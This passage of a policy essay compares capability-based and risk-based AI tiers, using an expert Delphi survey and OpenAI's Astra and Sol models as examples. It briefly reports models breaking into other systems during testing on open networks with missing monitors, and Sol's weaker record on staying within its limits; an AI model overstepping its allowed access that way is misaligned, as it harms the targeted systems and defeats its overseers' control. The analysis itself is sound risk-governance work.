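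Under this proposal, better safeguards could move a system into a lower tier. The two versions of the model in the first example would be in different tiers if the boundary were between 0.01 and 0.2 added successes a year. This fits the ordinary meaning of "risk tier" much better than the companies' current definitions do. But a classifier gap like Anthropic's would make the system's tier too low until someone noticed it, whereas a capability tier would still be correct.

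Caputo and colleagues think numerical estimates may suit cybersecurity, because companies already report attacks and because minor harm will probably appear before major harm. The break-ins during tests fit that expectation and gave OpenAI a reason to improve its isolation before it released Astra. The memo is less convincing when it illustrates the tiers with a risk matrix, because a matrix can put events with very different expected losses in the same cell.

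The memo also points out that society bears the combined risk from all developers, which is a problem for any one company's tier. If the ten groups in the example can choose between several equally capable models, they will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. A single unguarded model would add 0.2 successes a year, however carefully the other companies protect theirs.

Expert surveys can supply estimates for the whole industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study conducted in late 2025 with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would lead within five years to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

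If companies and governments continued their existing practices, the average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical measures to reduce the risks, it was above 5 percent for all 24 and above 10 percent for five, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyber attacks. Asking about both situations separated the hazard from the effect of precautions, which a capability tier does not do.

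An average severity rating can hide a difference in the probability of a catastrophe. In the study, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both averaged 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, but the experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competition. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference may be due to chance.

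These percentages are hard to use as measurements of risk. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The definition of catastrophe covers very unequal events, since it treats a loss of $100 billion like the loss of a million lives, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. The risk categories also overlap, so adding their percentages would count some events twice. If the 24 risks were separate and independent, a 5 percent chance of each would imply a 71 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, which the experts did not claim. None of the estimates is about a particular model, so they can help a government choose priorities but can't show whether OpenAI should have released Astra.

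### Whether capability tiers confuse hazard with risk

In the companies' defense, a capability tier gives early warning, which developers need because they have to prepare safeguards before they know how many people will try to misuse a model. OpenAI began strengthening its protections for Astra almost four weeks before release, based on evidence that could not have been used to estimate attacks per year. A tier that ignores safeguards also shows what could happen if they failed. If Astra's rating had dropped from Critical to High once it was trained to refuse more requests, staff might have felt free to relax the protections that had lowered the risk.

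Critics can reply that even an early warning can direct attention to the wrong models. The break-ins happened below OpenAI's top tier and depended on open networks and missing monitors. A company that reserves its strictest precautions for its most capable models may neglect a weaker model that behaves worse or has better opportunities to do harm. This is a good argument for adding checks on behaviour and test conditions, as OpenAI has done, but a weaker one against testing capability, because a model that could not break into other companies' systems would have done no damage on an open network.

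The charge of confusion is much stronger when a company or journalist reports the tier as a level of risk. Calling Astra a "critical risk" would imply that OpenAI had estimated the harm it was likely to do and found it extreme. Calling Sol a lower risk because it is only at High would ignore its worse record on refusing requests and staying within its limits. OpenAI's term "risk tiers" makes both mistakes more likely. The labels suggested earlier would describe Astra as "Critical in cybersecurity, demonstrated" and "High in biology, not ruled out". Neither label gives the probability of harm, which OpenAI would have to estimate and publish separately.
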